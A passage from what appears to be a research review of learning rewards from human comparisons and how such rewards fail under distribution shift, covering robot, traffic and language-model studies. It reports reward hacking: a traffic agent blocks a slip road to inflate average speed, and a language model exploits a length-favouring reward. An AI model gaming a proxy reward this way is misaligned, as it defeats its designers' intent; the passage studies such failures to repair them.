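With the original colours, the reward learned from one task had been right 98% of the time from states and 83% from images. A score of 17% after the swap means it had mostly learned to prefer red. Reasons didn't help in every task. When the network learned from all four tasks, accuracy from states in the task of pulling the larger cube was 86% with reasons and 91% without.

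The other training tasks matter because nothing in the method forces the direction for "larger" to represent size. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, the direction could represent redness instead. In the two-task experiments, the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, so colour could not explain "larger" in both. The table has no result for training with reasons on a single task, so it doesn't show whether reasons would help when every training environment shares the same misleading pattern.

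A person wouldn't have to explain every answer, since the two-task accuracy from states was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. But a program supplied all the answers and reasons, and in the cube tasks it always gave the true reason. A person might instead say she prefers a route because it is shorter when she actually dislikes the dog beside the alternative. ReCouPLe would then train the network to ignore the dog. The researchers leave noisy reasons and tests on real robots to future work.

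The colour swap is a severe test of familiar features in a new arrangement, because it reverses a pattern that held in every training comparison for that task. Size and colour were both present from the start, so the swap does not test unseen features.

### Reusing answers on a different robot

Different robot bodies can turn similar commands into different movements, so moving a learned reward from one robot to another tests whether it still works when actions have different effects. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human comparisons for each of several robot tasks and reused them on a new task without asking anyone about it. A network learns to represent each comparison by the difference between its two trajectories. For each new pair of trajectories, the method finds old comparisons that play a similar role and predicts which trajectory is better by a vote among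 their labels.

If 80% of the votes from the matching old comparisons favor the first trajectory, the method prefers it with a confidence of 0.8. It then reduces this confidence if the new pair looks unlike anything in the old data. For a pair whose representation has twice the usual error, the method multiplies the confidence by about 0.14, so the final weight is 0.11 and the guess has little influence on the reward.

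Performance was 5 to 15 percentage points lower when the old comparisons came from a different robot than when they came from the same one. A rival method that matched raw movements fared much worse. The researchers assume that people want similar things in related tasks, such as efficient movement and stable contact with objects. This may be wrong even when two tasks look alike. Someone who likes a robot to close drawers briskly may want it to handle glasses slowly, and the old answers would then favor the wrong trajectory with high confidence. The tests mainly measured whether the robots completed benchmark tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether such personal preferences carried over.

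### Correcting the reward after watching the agent

A designer can ask for more comparisons once the agent has learned to exploit the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) first train an agent on a proxy reward. A person then compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference agent, such as an older controller. A network learns a correction from the answers, the next agent trains on the proxy plus the correction, and the cycle repeats.

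One of their tasks shows why the reference agent helps. The designer wants traffic to flow, and the proxy rewards the average speed of all vehicles. The trained agent uses its self-driving cars to block a slip road, which keeps the motorway fast by preventing anyone from joining it. A reference agent that drives roughly like a person doesn't do this, so the comparison shows the fault, whereas random trajectories would rarely include a blockade.

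Suppose the proxy gives the blockade a reward of 10 and the reference trajectory 4, but the person prefers the reference. The network could add 7 to the reference trajectory or subtract 7 from the blockade. The method favours subtraction, because addition would also reward the reference agent's mistakes. It also discourages changes to the reward of trajectories that the proxy already ranks correctly. The researchers weaken both tendencies over time, in case the proxy has other kinds of faults.

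The tests covered traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gardening game. After two corrections, the method produced better behaviour than every rival in three tasks and matched the best rival in traffic control. The rivals included learning the reward from comparisons alone and the residual method of Cao and colleagues, which also adds a learned correction to a proxy. The final agents outperformed their reference agents in all four tasks. Results were worse and less stable when the usual learning rule replaced the one that favours subtraction.

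A program with access to the true reward answered all the questions, and the researchers tested each repaired reward in the environment where they had repaired it. The experiments therefore test a shift that the agent causes itself, when better optimisation leads it to behaviour that earlier comparisons didn't cover, rather than any of the three changes described at the start. Repair has to continue as the agent finds such behaviour. In the insulin task, the agent's behaviour eventually got worse when it trained on the repaired reward for longer than it had during the repair.

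A designer could repeat the process in a new environment, but the agent has to show the bad behaviour first, so the approach suits a simulator better than a real road. Once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is provably at least as good as the reference agent's, assuming error-free comparisons between all the trajectories that the two agents can produce. This guarantee is weak if the reference agent is poor.

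### Reward models for language

Developers of language models face this problem on a much larger scale, because they use reward models to score responses that nobody has compared. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment that tested unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. A reward model picked the better response 72.3% of the time on familiar material. Translating the prompts into other languages reduced this to 70.3%, while replacing some words of the responses with random ones reduced it to 65.7%. The result suggests that new behaviour can be harder for a reward model to judge than new requests, although random word replacement is an artificial change.

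Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on different collections of comparisons that shared a broad aim. They trained a small model on the labels in one collection, then trained a larger one on the small model's judgements. Results varied, even with a training method they designed to preserve the larger model's general knowledge. In one case, the larger model learned from the HelpSteer3 collection. It did 0.3 percentage points better than the small model on new comparisons from that collection, 4.7 points better on a second collection about helpfulness, and 2.6 points worse on a third.

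A good result on one collection doesn't guarantee even an improvement on another. But the collections differ in their annotation rules and their annotators' preferences, as well as in their prompts. If the annotators of two collections wanted different things, a reward model that learned perfectly from the first would still make mistakes on the second. A fair test of distribution shift would use the same annotators for both.

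Benchmark scores can also exaggerate the effect of new prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new prompts collected from people, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the older RewardBench. But in most of the new cases the reward model must pick one good response out of four (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), whereas the older benchmark used pairs. A reward model that scores the good response above any single bad one 90% of the time would score it above all three bad ones 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. That drop would account for 17 of the 20 points even if the new prompts were no harder.

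*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on varied preferences, using prompts that each make one of four responses the right choice for a particular user. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. By the same arithmetic, this corresponds to about 79% accuracy on pairs of responses, so the model's choices reflect the user's stated needs but are still often wrong.

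### Why more of the old comparisons may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how a reward model can become inaccurate as the language model changes, even with unlimited comparisons of the language model's original responses. This can happen when the reward model can't represent the person's preferences exactly, because the version that fits best then depends on which responses are compared.

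Suppose a response of $x$ hundred words is worth $6x-x^2$ to the reader, so the ideal length is 300 words. The reward model can represent only a straight line, and all its data concern responses of up to 200 words. In that range longer is better, and the best line rises by 4 for every hundred words. A language model that optimises this line will write longer and longer responses. At 600 words the response is worth 0 to the reader, compared with 9 at the ideal length. More data about responses of up to 200 words would not correct this, but data about responses of 400 to 600 words would give a line that falls by 4 per hundred words.

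Ackermann and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. If the current language model is 10 times as likely as the original to write one of the two responses and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison gets a weight of 10 × 2 = 20. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this produced better results than standard training without any new human answers.

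The remedy needs old comparisons that resemble the new behaviour. If none of the original responses had more than 200 words, no weighting of them could show that 600 is too many. If only a few did, those few, including any mistakes the annotators made about them, would largely determine the new reward model. The researchers prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

### Marking down the unfamiliar

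We can also trust a reward model less when a response looks unfamiliar. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this when a reward model picks the best of many responses. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. They then subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward, because the predictions tend to be poor for unusual responses.

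The second network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then tested on that set and two harder ones. The table shows how often the response selected from 512 candidates was correct.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
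| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The combination worked best on the familiar problems. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the response that the reward model rated highest reached 17.3% accuracy when there were fewer responses to choose from, but with 512, the highest-rated response was nearly always wrong. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the response that looked most typical was right 13 times as often.

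The prediction error can rise because an input is unlike the training data, even when the candidate rewards don't disagree, as they must for a posterior to be wide. Yu and colleagues tested only language models, but a robot might use a similar signal to notice lava without a feature for it, as long as lava produces unusual sensor readings.

How typical a response looks is still a poor measure of whether it is correct. In one example, the penalty for unusual responses moved a long, wrong answer from first place among 1,000 responses to 996th. That answer had also failed to present its result in the required format, which made it easy to recognise as unusual. The penalty might not lower the rank of a wrong answer in the usual format, and it could lower the rank of an excellent but original one.

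### What a fair test would hold out

A fair test would introduce each kind of change separately, with one set of test environments that rearranges familiar features and another that changes what actions do. For language models, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives an example of how to choose the test material. Its pairs of training and test domains include Reddit posts and news articles for summarization, and engineering and cooking for question answering.

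To test features nobody foresaw, experimenters would have to leave them out of the candidate rewards, the simulator and any instructions to a language model, not just out of the queries as the batch experiment did. Someone outside the team should choose the features, since a designer who knows that lava is coming will prepare for it. The test also needs many hidden features, because a method that mishandles 14% of them still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 trials without a failure.

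The people who answered the questions should also judge what the trained agent does in the new environments, because measuring the reward's accuracy on random pairs can miss the one mistake that the agent exploits. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) had an answer key, so it could check its reward on all 25,600 responses that a language model produced during each training run. Human judges could cover only a sample, which should include the trajectories with the highest learned reward.

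The test should count serious failures separately as well as report average regret, because driving into lava once in a hundred runs could barely change the average. It should also record how many further answers the agent needed to recover from each failure, and whether it was uncertain beforehand, since an agent that fails without warning is more dangerous than one that stops and asks, even if both earn the same reward.

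The most informative comparison would be with a reward learned from the same person's answers in the new environment. Suppose the original learned reward ranks 90% of pairs correctly in the old environment and 70% in the new one. If the reward learned in the new environment reaches only 72%, the new environment is harder to judge, and the shift between environments lowers accuracy by only 2 points. If it reaches 95%, the shift lowers accuracy by 25 points.

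Every method should get the same amount of the person's time, counting any time they take to give reasons or study new maps. The alternatives should include a hand-tuned proxy reward, a reward learned from answers about a single environment, and a simple agent that uses part of the time to ask a few questions once it is in the new environment. If the simple agent does as well as one with an elaborate method for generalising old answers, the designer would do better to save some of the person's time for questions in the new environment.
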